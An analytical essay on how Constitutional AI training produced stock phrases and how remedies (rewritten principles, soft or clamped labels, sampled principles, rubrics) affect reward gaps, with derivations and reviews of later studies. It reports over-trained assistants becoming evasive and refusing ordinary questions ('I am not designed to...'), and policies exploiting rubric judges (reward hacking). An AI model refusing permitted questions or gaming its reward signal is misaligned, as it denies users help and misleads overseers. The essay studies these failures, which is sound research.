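The evidence for boilerplate in *Constitutional AI* consists of a short description and a few sample replies. The paper does not report how many replies contained stock phrases or when in training they became common. It says that rewriting the principles, drawing labels from all sixteen of them, and using softer labels "qualitatively" seemed to make responses better and more varied. It reports no comparison of boilerplate with and without any of these remedies.

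The paper's human ratings don't measure how often a model repeats a phrase across conversations. Crowdworkers made 18,409 comparisons between models, each between two replies at a single point in a conversation. A kind-sounding sentence can help a reply win even if the model says it to everyone.

The researchers could fairly easily have counted stock phrases. For a separate measure of harmfulness, they sampled 256 replies to each of 64 red-team prompts at various stages of training. Those replies, more than 16,000 per stage, would have been enough to plot the frequency of stock phrases against training time. Repeating the count for runs that differed in only one remedy would have tested the remedies too.

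The observation is still credible, since stock phrases are easy to notice in samples and the researchers were reporting a flaw in their own method, with printed examples. The claims about remedies need more caution, because it is hard to tell from reading samples from a few models which of several simultaneous changes reduced the stock phrases.

### Rewriting the principles

The most direct remedy was to tell the feedback model what to avoid. Three of its sixteen principles discourage replies that are too preachy, accusatory, condescending or "overly-reactive". Bai and colleagues write that this kind of wording seemed to improve behaviour. In 2023, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* likewise reported that models sometimes became "judgmental or annoying", so the company added principles asking for a proportionate response. It presented this as a sign that developers can easily adjust such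 models. It also reported that much longer and more specific principles tended to work less well, which limits how many warnings a single principle can include.

Each comparison uses only one principle, so a warning affects a label only when the principle containing it is drawn. Three of the sixteen principles contain warnings, which means the warnings affect about 19% of the harmlessness comparisons, or 34,000 labels. The 2023 list had grown to 58 principles and contained the same three warnings, slightly reworded. If principles were drawn uniformly, the warnings would have applied to about 5% of comparisons.

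The warnings are also aimed at harshness. "You are valued and worthy" is neither preachy nor accusatory, and a judge instructed to avoid accusations might even prefer it. Two other principles on the 2023 list, which Anthropic adapted from rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, seem better suited to stopping the comforting phrases. One is to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user", and the other is to choose the one that makes the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user. Anthropic does not report how either affected boilerplate.

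*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) is the nearest thing to a controlled test of rewritten principles. It compared two models trained with the same data, settings and random seeds but different constitutions. One used Anthropic's 2023 list, and the other used principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. The public constitution put less emphasis on avoiding reactive, condescending or accusatory replies, and the model trained on it sounded less polite and deferential on controversial topics. The researchers thought the difference in emphasis might be part of the reason.

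This is only weak evidence that such warnings affect tone. The two constitutions shared only about half their concepts, and the observation about tone comes from reading replies to prompts that two of the researchers had designed to bring out differences. The politer model also did worse on at least one question. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it refused to answer, while the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real.

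### Over-training at 175 billion parameters

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a similar decline in more detail. Anthropic's researchers trained a 175-billion-parameter assistant with nine principles about what is good for humanity. They trained its reward model on 97,706 AI-labelled comparisons and no human labels for helpfulness. The labels were soft, and the researchers drew a principle at random for each one, so the training already used two of the remedies from 2022.

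The assistant seemed to perform best after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. After that it became evasive and often began replies with "I am not designed to ..." or "I am not qualified to ...", which the researchers call a sign of over-training. One test question asked it to choose between immortality and limitless power. At the start it chose immortality and explained why. After 100 steps it gave the same answer with more caveats, and after 250 it declined to choose. After 500 steps it said it was not designed to give advice on such matters, recommended talking to friends or mental health professionals, and offered a list of counselling resources.

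By an automated score, this assistant grew steadily less harmful and ended as the most harmless of the three models in the experiment, so a developer who relied on that score would have kept training. But crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. They eventually rated it less harmless too, because they had been instructed to mark down evasive replies.

A second assistant did not become evasive. Its reward model also learned from 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the researchers think this data made the difference. That is plausible, since an unhelpful stock reply then earns less reward, but the experiment does not isolate the data's effect because the researchers also converted this assistant's AI labels to hard ones. The two runs do show that soft labels and randomly drawn principles were not enough to prevent over-training.

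The third assistant followed the 2022 recipe closely, with all sixteen principles, clamped labels and the same helpfulness comparisons. It had its own stock phrase, a closing question about whether that answered the question, which appears in ten of its printed replies about AI systems' wishes and identity. The second assistant was trained on the same helpfulness data, but its replies to the same questions do not end this way, which suggests the habit came from the constitutional comparisons. Ten replies are a small sample, but they come from a model trained with every remedy that the 2022 paper recommends.

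### Replications with open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have since tried the method on much smaller models. *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and DPO. In a test of ten red-team prompts, the resulting model avoided undesirable content on all ten and the baseline on five, with no clear loss of helpfulness. Hugging Face then changed two principles to ask for sarcasm and humour. It found the DPO version of this model "a bit too over-trained and snarky" and recommended the version from before preference training.

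Their data help explain that outcome. In every pair, they labeled the rewritten reply as better than the original, without asking a judge to compare the two. Any habit that runs through the rewrites, such as a snarky opening, therefore appears in the preferred reply on prompt after prompt, so DPO pushes the model to use it more.

Repetition was more extreme in a replication with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, described in *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025). The replication trained the model with DPO on about 5,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The share of harmful requests that got past the model's defences fell from 71% to 42%, and its average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. In some replies, the model repeated closing lines over and over, thanking the user and wishing them a great day.

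Zhang attributes the loops to the supervised stage, where many rewritten answers contained strings of repeated emojis that the small model learned to imitate. If so, faulty training examples caused the problem, not over-optimisation of a score. The symptom also differs, since the small model repeated itself within a single reply, while Anthropic's boilerplate recurred across replies to different prompts.

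Zhang's 2026 Stanford student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used a second model to remove emojis and repeated sentences from the data before each stage of training. Training then ran smoothly, and the model's accuracy at ranking response pairs rose from 32% to 68%. However, Zhang had not yet measured repetition in the finished model's replies. Ranking accuracy is a poor substitute, because Rafailov and colleagues found that it has almost no relation to the quality of a DPO model's own responses.

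### Anthropic's later recipe

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of separate principles it had used in training with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude, its AI model. Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic therefore still uses AI preference labels based on a written constitution.

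*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the newer safety training. It begins with synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, followed by fine-tuning on carefully written responses and then reinforcement learning in varied environments. The researchers designed these methods to stop harmful actions such as blackmail and did not test their effect on stock phrases.

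One result from Kutasov and colleagues does bear on learned rewards. To teach a model to resist temptations to act unethically, they tried several ways of choosing example transcripts for it to learn from. Selecting transcripts with an AI judge that checked for bad behaviour reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Selecting them by their score from Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, and they believe this reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. Examples that explained the ethical reasoning behind a good decision reduced the rate to about 3%.

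Outsiders know less about how Anthropic turns the new constitution into training signals. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* asks the company to publish more about the process, and says that even an overview as short as the one that came with the 2023 constitution would be useful to researchers.

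## The first remedy: softer preference labels

Softer preference labels are the easiest to analyse of the remedies Anthropic tried in 2022. In a short calculation, we can use the label on a pair of responses to find the gap between their scores, then use that gap to find how often a stock phrase appears. This is useful because Bai and colleagues reported only their impressions of how much softer labels helped.

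### What Anthropic tried

In the first version of Anthropic's method, where the feedback model produced its answer immediately, Bai and colleagues got "much better results" with soft labels than with hard ones.

In the second version, the feedback model reasoned first and typically named the better option in its reasoning, which made its labels nearly certain. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 20 and 80 percent improved the results slightly, and the 40 to 60 percent range the researchers adopted improved them further.

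Having the feedback model reason several times about each pair and averaging the results could also have recovered soft labels. If four attempts out of five put 99% on A and the fifth put 1% on A, the label would be 0.79. In a separate test of the judge's accuracy, averaging five attempts gave a small improvement. But the model would have to write five times as much reasoning for more than 180,000 comparisons, while clamping requires no extra reasoning.

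### Calibration

Bai and colleagues suspected that soft labels worked because they were fairly well calibrated. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives A a 70% chance of being better, A should be better about 70% of the time.

They had some reason to expect this. Earlier in 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al.) reported that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but got significantly worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Anthropic's feedback model was also a large pretrained model answering questions in this format.

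Bai and colleagues also compared the feedback model's probabilities, which were used as labels, with its accuracy on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. However, researchers had written those questions with a right answer in mind. Two replies from the same assistant to the same prompt are often harder to rank, so the good calibration may not carry over to the training pairs.

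The two versions also used different judges, which complicates the comparison. The immediate answers came from a pretrained model, and the reasoned ones came from an RLHF-trained assistant. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked miscalibrated until the sampling temperature was raised to 2.5. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5 and turns a probability of 99% into 86%. Some of the overconfidence may therefore have come from the judge's training rather than its reasoning.

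Reasoning can itself narrow the spread of a judge's verdicts, though. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the same judges with and without reasoning. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on one benchmark, the average standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lost spread was useful information. Across models and settings, averaging over the judge's possible verdicts was more accurate than taking the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases.

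More recent judges are often overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated their accuracy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same problem on a set of 490 pairs. Where the judge's next-word probabilities most strongly favoured A, they averaged 98% for A, but A won 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability as a number worked better. In the top group, the stated probabilities averaged 88%, and A won 76% of the time.

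Developers can also train a judge to be calibrated. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes judges that learn to match the whole distribution of preferences for a pair of responses. Few datasets have enough human ratings per pair to train such judges, so the researchers used labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge trained on these labels may be calibrated to Gemini's preferences but not to people's.

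It is also unclear how much calibration improves the final policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, using a judge's estimate that the answer was correct as the reward. Their judge's calibration error during training was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge using the same model. The policies trained with the two judges scored 76.8% and 75.5% on a maths test, a difference within the noise. When they trained only on hard problems, even the better judge became overconfident: its average estimate was a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% of answers were. They also note that DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 use AI judges in training, but their technical reports contain no information on whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

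### Soft labels, label smoothing and clamping

A soft label is an estimate of the probability that one response is better than the other. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) lists votes from several human raters and scores from an AI judge as two common sources. If seven of ten raters prefer response A, the label is 0.7.

Label smoothing softens every hard label by the same amount ε, so it adds no information about which cases were close. Clamping falls in between because it keeps the judge's probability when it is inside the permitted range and otherwise replaces it with the nearest limit. The table shows the label each method produces from the judge's probability that A is better.

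| Judge's probability | Hard | Soft | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% | Smoothed, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last two columns differ only when the judge's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Anthropic's reasoning judge nearly always gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so its clamped labels were almost the same as smoothed labels with ε = 0.4. That is very heavy smoothing, since ε = 0.5 would erase the preference.

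### From labels to reward gaps

Let g be the reward gap r(A) − r(B), and let p be the label. The reward model predicts that A wins with probability σ(g), and the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to g is

σ(g) − p

The loss is lowest where this slope is zero. Setting σ(g) = p and solving for g gives

g = log(p / (1 − p))

| Label p | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
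| 80% | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no limit |

A soft label gives the reward model a target for the gap between its scores for the two responses, whereas a hard label of 1 makes training widen the gap without limit. With a label of 0.6, training widens the gap if it is below about 0.41 and narrows it if it is above.

A real reward model learns from many pairs at once. When pairs differ in the same way, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals their average label, so hard labels from people can still produce a moderate gap. Suppose the two replies in each of 100 pairs are identical except that one contains a comforting phrase. If human raters choose the reply with the phrase 60 times, the average label is 0.6 and the target gap is 0.41. But a judge model might give the reply with the phrase a 60% chance of being better in every pair. Converting those judgments to hard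 labels would give the phrase 100 wins out of 100, and the gap would have no limit. Soft labels would keep the target at 0.41.

Human raters often disagree about close calls, which keeps the reward gap between the two responses small. A judge model tends to decide similar close calls the same way each time, so hard labels can make a slight preference look certain. This may explain why soft labels helped so much with an AI judge, though Bai and colleagues do not make this argument.

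Clamping can also shrink a gap too far. If the phrase helps in 75 pairs out of 100 and a near-certain judge labels every pair correctly, the average hard label is 0.75, which gives a gap of 1.10. Clamping the labels to 40–60 percent lowers the average to 0.55 and the gap to 0.20.

### What this does to a stock phrase

These gaps can replace the bonus of 1 in the earlier example, where a phrase began in 2% of responses. Since exp(g) equals p/(1 − p), the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of seeing the phrase by

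(p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

The next table assumes a near-certain judge that always prefers the reply with the phrase when two replies are otherwise equal.

| λ | Labels clamped to 40–60% | Labels clamped to 20–80% | Labels of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 25% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 54% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 98.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

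At λ = 0.2, the phrase is occasional with the 40–60 clamp and almost universal with the 20–80 clamp. This fits Anthropic's report that 40–60 percent worked better than 20–80. But the narrower clamp only delays the problem as λ falls. The phrase reaches half of all responses at λ = 1.18 with labels of 99%, at 0.36 with the 20–80 clamp and at 0.10 with the 40–60 clamp.

Anthropic used a much smaller λ than any of these. Bai and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning settings from the company's earlier assistants, which included λ = 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 0.004 is enough to put the phrase in half of all responses, so the exact solution would contain it in almost every response under either clamp. Training must have stopped well before the policy reached that solution.

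If so, softer labels probably helped by changing the course of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward varies little between the starting policy's responses. Softer labels shrink the gaps between rewards, so a policy trained for a fixed number of steps would not move as far. Some of the improvement Anthropic noticed could then have come from less optimisation, which stopping earlier would also have achieved. This is an inference, as no published experiment compares the clamped and unclamped runs at equal distances from the starting model.

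### Softer labels and the KL penalty

A softened label still favours the same response. If a judge prefers the comforting phrase, a 60% label still favours that phrase, and the reward model still learns a bonus for it. If softening divides every reward gap by the same number, it has the same effect on the exact solution as multiplying λ by that number, because the solution depends only on r/λ. With a near-certain judge, replacing the 20–80 clamp with the 40–60 clamp divides the gaps by 3.4. The temperature correction for RLHF judges divides every target gap by 2.5.

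*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same relationship from the other direction. It studies training on samples that over-represent high-reward responses, which can multiply the reward by a factor α without changing the KL penalty. This divides the effective penalty by α. In a simulation with α above 1, the intended objective peaked after about 70 steps and then fell. With α below 1, it levelled off at a much lower reward without falling.

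In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty acted only like early stopping, so uniform softening should not raise the peak gold reward either. It would delay over-optimisation, which is useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop, but it would not correct the reward model's mistakes.

Landesberg proves that in best-of-n sampling, rescaling scores without reordering them never changes which response wins, except when scores tie. If the gaps between a reward model's scores were uniformly smaller, the same responses would win, including those with stock phrases.

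### Where the equivalence fails

Soft labels do not shrink every gap equally. They shrink close calls much more than clear ones, and no choice of λ can do that. Suppose a calibrated judge gives a 55% preference to a comforting phrase and a 99% preference to an answer that leaves out dangerous instructions. The labels then lead to these target gaps:

| Labels | Gap for the phrase | Gap for the safer answer | Ratio |
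|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | no limit | no limit | none |
| Soft | 0.20 | 4.60 | 23 |
| Clamped to 20–80% | 0.20 | 1.39 | 7 |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 2 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |

If both features start in 2% of responses and λ = 1, soft labels raise the phrase to 2.4% and the safer answer to 67%. Under label smoothing, the two have the same gap, so the policy adopts them equally at every λ. This difference may be the main advantage of real soft labels over smoothing, though this is inferred from the loss function. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels reduce the learning of ambiguous preferences.

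The advantage disappears if the judge gives 99% for both features. With a judge like that, heavy clamping can even be more accurate. In Landesberg's data, a label of 0.98 would give a target gap of 3.89, but a win rate of 61% corresponds to a gap of only 0.45, close to the 0.41 that the 40–60 clamp gives. If Anthropic's reasoning judge was similarly overconfident, the clamp may have worked because it happened to bring the labels closer to the judge's true accuracy.

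Another way to shrink gaps unevenly is to transform the scores after training the reward model. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The same increase in r then raises the reward less when the response is already good. For example, a phrase that adds 1 point to r raises the new reward by 0.81 if the response was 2 points below the reference, but by only 0.08 if it was 2 points above. A policy that already answers well therefore gains little from adding the phrase.

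**Reward scaling.** Many training programs remove the scale of the reward, which would cancel uniform softening. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source versions of PPO standardise the scores, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, before they apply the KL penalty. Halving every gap between scores also halves the standard deviation, so the standardised scores stay the same. Adjusting λ to hold the KL divergence near a target would have a similar effect, since the program would lower λ until the policy had moved as far as it did with the original labels. Kwa and colleagues describe this adjustment as common, although Lambert reports that most modern implementations use a fixed penalty.

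Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to each prompt and usually standardises the scores within that group. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 can then have about the same effect as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55.

Standardising scores across responses to the same prompt could particularly encourage boilerplate, because on some prompts it removes even the advantage of real soft labels. Suppose eight responses to a prompt have equal scores, except that one earns a small bonus for a comforting phrase. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper about recommendation systems, gives a formula by which the response with the phrase gets a standardised score of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the bonus is 0.2 or 4. The policy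 therefore receives a strong push towards the phrase, however soft the label was.

Developers can avoid this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards with this change. Agnihotri and Kapoor also leave out the division, to preserve the scale of their judge's probabilities.

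**Helpfulness and harmlessness.** Softening only some of the labels changes the balance between goals. Bai and colleagues clamped only the AI labels for harmlessness and treated the human comparisons for helpfulness as hard labels of equal weight. This made harmlessness count for less relative to helpfulness, whereas a larger λ would have weakened both.

Clamping preference labels to between 40% and 60% can reverse the reward model's ranking of two replies. Suppose the model adds separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a reply with a harsh lecture scores 4.60 points higher than a calmer one on harmlessness but 1 point lower on helpfulness. The lecture then scores 3.60 points higher overall. With the clamp, its harmlessness advantage falls to 0.41, so the calmer reply scores 0.59 points higher overall.

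Too much weight on harmlessness had made Anthropic's earlier assistants evasive, so reducing that weight could plausibly have improved the constitution-trained models too. The researchers do not discuss this possibility. They could have tested it by keeping the AI labels hard and giving them less weight in the reward model's loss. In Anthropic's 2023 runs, the assistant that avoided evasiveness with the help of human helpfulness data had hard AI labels, which hints that the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness may matter more than softness.

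## The second remedy: labels drawn from sixteen principles

Drawing one principle at random for each comparison changes the criterion for each verdict, while softer labels change how strongly the verdict counts. Bai and colleagues called this random draw ensembling, a word that usually means combining several verdicts on the same case. Here each pair got only one verdict, under one principle, and each principle accounted for about 11,400 of the 182,831 harmlessness labels. The averaging happened when the researchers fitted one reward model to all the labels.

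The researchers report that drawing labels from sixteen principles made the reward model's behaviour "notably more robust" than using the same principle for every label. This was a qualitative judgement without figures, like their other claims about remedies, and they do not define robustness.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of adding principles at an earlier stage of training, when a model rewrites its own harmful answers. Adding principles did not significantly change the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. They expected more principles to make the answers more varied, which would help the policy explore during reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. We can't infer from this work how the number of principles affects the preference labels.

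### What the reward model learns

Let p₁ to p₁₆ be the probabilities that the feedback model gives to response A under each principle. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so averaging it over sixteen equally likely principles gives the ordinary loss with the average probability as its label. The formula for the target gap stays the same, with that average in place of p:

g = log(p̄ / (1 − p̄)), where p̄ = (p₁ + … + p₁₆) / 16

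The reward model's input does not include the principle behind each label, so the model learns p̄ as the average across similar pairs, none of which is labeled p̄.

Suppose two principles favour a stock phrase at 0.9, twelve are indifferent at 0.5, and two disfavour it at 0.2. The average is 0.5125 and the gap is 0.05. If every label came from one of the two favourable principles, the gap would be 2.2. The table shows the exact solution at each gap for a phrase that initially appears in 2% of responses.

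| Principles (invented probabilities) | Average label | Target gap | Responses with the phrase at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principle at 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| Two at 0.9, twelve at 0.5, two at 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 3.3% |
| Five at 0.8, eleven at 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 79% |
| All sixteen at 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.20 | over 99.9% |

Unlike label smoothing and the KL penalty, averaging is selective. A feature that every principle favours, such as leaving out dangerous instructions, keeps its full gap, while a feature that only a few favour loses most of its gap. This is a good reason to expect ensembling to help against boilerplate that depends on the wording of one principle.

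The third row is probably closer to Anthropic's constitution, in which five principles favour friendly replies and the others weigh little against them. In that row, the phrase still appears in most responses. Anthropic's λ was much smaller, so, as with softer labels, the practical benefit would have depended on when training stopped.

Averaging also weakens good objections. If the label for a phrase is correctly 0.1 under one principle and 0.5 under the other fifteen, the gap is only −0.10, compared with −2.20 for that principle alone. The reward model cannot distinguish a flaw that shows up under only one principle from a quirk of that principle.

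Another design would ask the feedback model about every principle for every pair and use the average as the label. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* suggests that this might produce better data but leaves it to future work because of the compute required. With that project's nine principles and 97,706 comparisons, it would have taken about 880,000 judgements. By the derivation above, the target gap would be the same, but the labels would be less noisy, which matters most when there are few similar pairs to average over.

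### How this overlaps with softer labels

When labels from different principles disagree, their average is a soft target even if every label is hard. If the labels from ten of the sixteen principles favor the reply with the phrase and six favor the other, the average label is 0.625. The next table compares hard labels with a near-certain judge's labels clamped to 40–60 percent, the combination Anthropic used for its main models.

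| Principles choosing the phrase | Average hard label | Gap with hard labels | Gap with clamped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 of 16 | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 14 of 16 | 0.875 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| 16 of 16 | 1 | no limit | 0.41 |

So the two remedies partly overlap, and a developer who already uses one should expect less from adding the other. But they are not interchangeable. Sampling principles works much better if the labels keep the judge's uncertainty. In the earlier example with two favourable and two unfavourable principles, suppose the twelve indifferent ones favour the phrase very slightly, at 0.51. With soft labels, the average is 0.52 and the gap is 0.08. With hard labels, each slight preference becomes a full vote, so the phrase wins under fourteen of the sixteen principles and the gap is 1.95.

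### Sixteen principles, one judge

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from one principle to the next. Anthropic's principles overlap a good deal. Eleven of the sixteen contain "harmless", "harmful" or "harmfulness", and two are nearly identical instructions to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response.

The same feedback model also applies all sixteen principles. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a joint bias term and random noise. Averaging more verdicts from the same judge reduces the noise but leaves the bias. If a judge gives the response with a warm closing sentence a 60% chance of winning under every principle, the target gap is 0.41 with one principle, sixteen or a thousand. This preference is a shared bias, an error that every member of the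 ensemble makes in the same direction.

Several studies have looked for such biases in judges that score separate criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on five criteria.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one common factor, with loadings of about 0.8, while scores for conciseness and safety were almost unrelated to it. Part of the overlap among the first three may be real, since a correct answer is often also complete and well written.

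*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) allows for this by removing the effect of overall essay quality before comparing a judge's scores on different traits. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across twelve AI judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. If the errors of sixteen principles had a correlation of 0.26, averaging them would cut the error variance to 31% of its original size, compared with 6% if the errors were independent. Adding more principles could not bring it below 26%. Human raters show the same effect. On two sets of essays that trained raters had also marked, no AI judge showed it more strongly than the more affected of the two human raters.

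Judges also differ in how closely they follow written criteria. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), a judge's scores on the stated criteria explained 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Rewriting or adding principles can do little about the part of a verdict that does not depend on them.

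### A separate reward model for each principle

Bai and colleagues proposed generating labels along dozens of behavioural axes and studying how the resulting reward models correlate. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, did something similar with twelve narrow principles, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and repetitiveness. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared each pair of responses on one principle at a time, with instructions to ignore their other qualities. Williams trained a separate reward model for each principle and combined their scores during reinforcement learning. Some principles produced strongly correlated labels, but the reward models had clearly not all learned the same thing.

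Keeping the reward models separate lets a developer choose how to combine their scores. In the example with two favourable and two unfavourable principles, averaging the sixteen scores gives the phrase a bonus of 0.10, about the same as pooling the labels. Taking the lowest score instead would turn the bonus into a penalty of 1.39, if the two responses were otherwise equal on every principle. One unfavourable principle is then enough to stop the phrase, but a mistaken one can also block a good response.

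Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the median and the minimum. All seven beat a single reward model trained on mixed principles, and the differences among the seven were indistinguishable from noise. Williams also included twelve reward models trained on the ordinary mixed labels as a baseline, to check that any benefit came from separating the principles and not just from having more models.

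Crowdworkers preferred a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way to the single-reward version by a large margin. But in GPT-4-Turbo's evaluations, the advantage shrank as the policies grew, and even the largest policy was very small by current standards. Williams suggests that the method probably reduces over-optimisation but did not measure how quality changed as optimisation continued. The repetitiveness principle would not solve the boilerplate problem, because its reward model scores one response at a time.

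The separate scores did expose one flaw in the data. When Williams fitted weights to a set of human preferences, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, which means people had tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer could correct this by setting that weight to zero, whereas correcting a single pooled reward model would require relabelling and retraining.

### One general principle

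Anthropic's 2023 experiments replaced specific rules with the general idea of doing what is best for humanity. They still used nine principles, all versions of that idea, so they did not test one principle against many. The researchers sampled from the nine because they expected this to make the reward model more robust.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* includes a controlled comparison of general and specific principles. One reward model learned from labels based on twenty specific principles, four for each of five unwanted traits, such as a stated desire for power. Another learned from the same questions and responses, labelled with the nine general principles. The general model came close to the specific one on some of the traits, but on statements about an AI's self-identity it chose the better answer only about 60% of the time. The general model did better on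 broader tests of harmlessness and helpfulness. The paper does not report whether either set of principles led to more boilerplate.

The over-trained assistant still adopted the stock opening "I am not designed to ...". This may be because a reply that disclaims all goals and opinions looks safe for humanity under any of the nine wordings, and none of them requires the reply to answer the user's question. Averaging over nine versions of one idea can remove quirks of wording, but the averaged labels still reward any behavior that all nine versions favor.

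A general principle also leaves more of the decision to the feedback model. The researchers call this a potentially huge problem, because what the model rates as good for humanity depends on its training data in ways nobody fully understands.

### Rubrics as ensembles

By 2026, many developers were training models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge checks a response against every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. A rubric is therefore an ensemble in which every criterion counts towards the reward for every response. Researchers have measured how well rubrics withstand optimisation.

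Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. They checked the training judge's decisions against those of a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later on. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. A stronger training judge kept the rates between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, in similar proportions.

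The rubric was not safe to optimise, even with accurate judging. After medical training with the stronger judge, the trained model beat the original on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubric, but the panel preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The rubrics contained about 26 criteria per prompt, but about 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding faults. Because most criteria favored adding content, averaging them could not cancel that bias. Mahmoud and colleagues note that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy criteria about safety. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational, but Anthropic's sixteen principles had a similar imbalance, with only three warning against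 overreaction or preachiness.

### Drawing new criteria at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest measured test of random sampling. At each training step, they removed a random part of the rubric and scored all sixteen responses to a prompt on the remaining criteria. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on separate benchmarks.

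Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Removing about half the criteria at each step hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline:

| 8-billion-parameter model, steps 400–600 | Full rubric | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: gold score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
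| Medical: criteria wrongly credited | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science: gold score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science: criteria wrongly credited | 37.3% | 29.5% |

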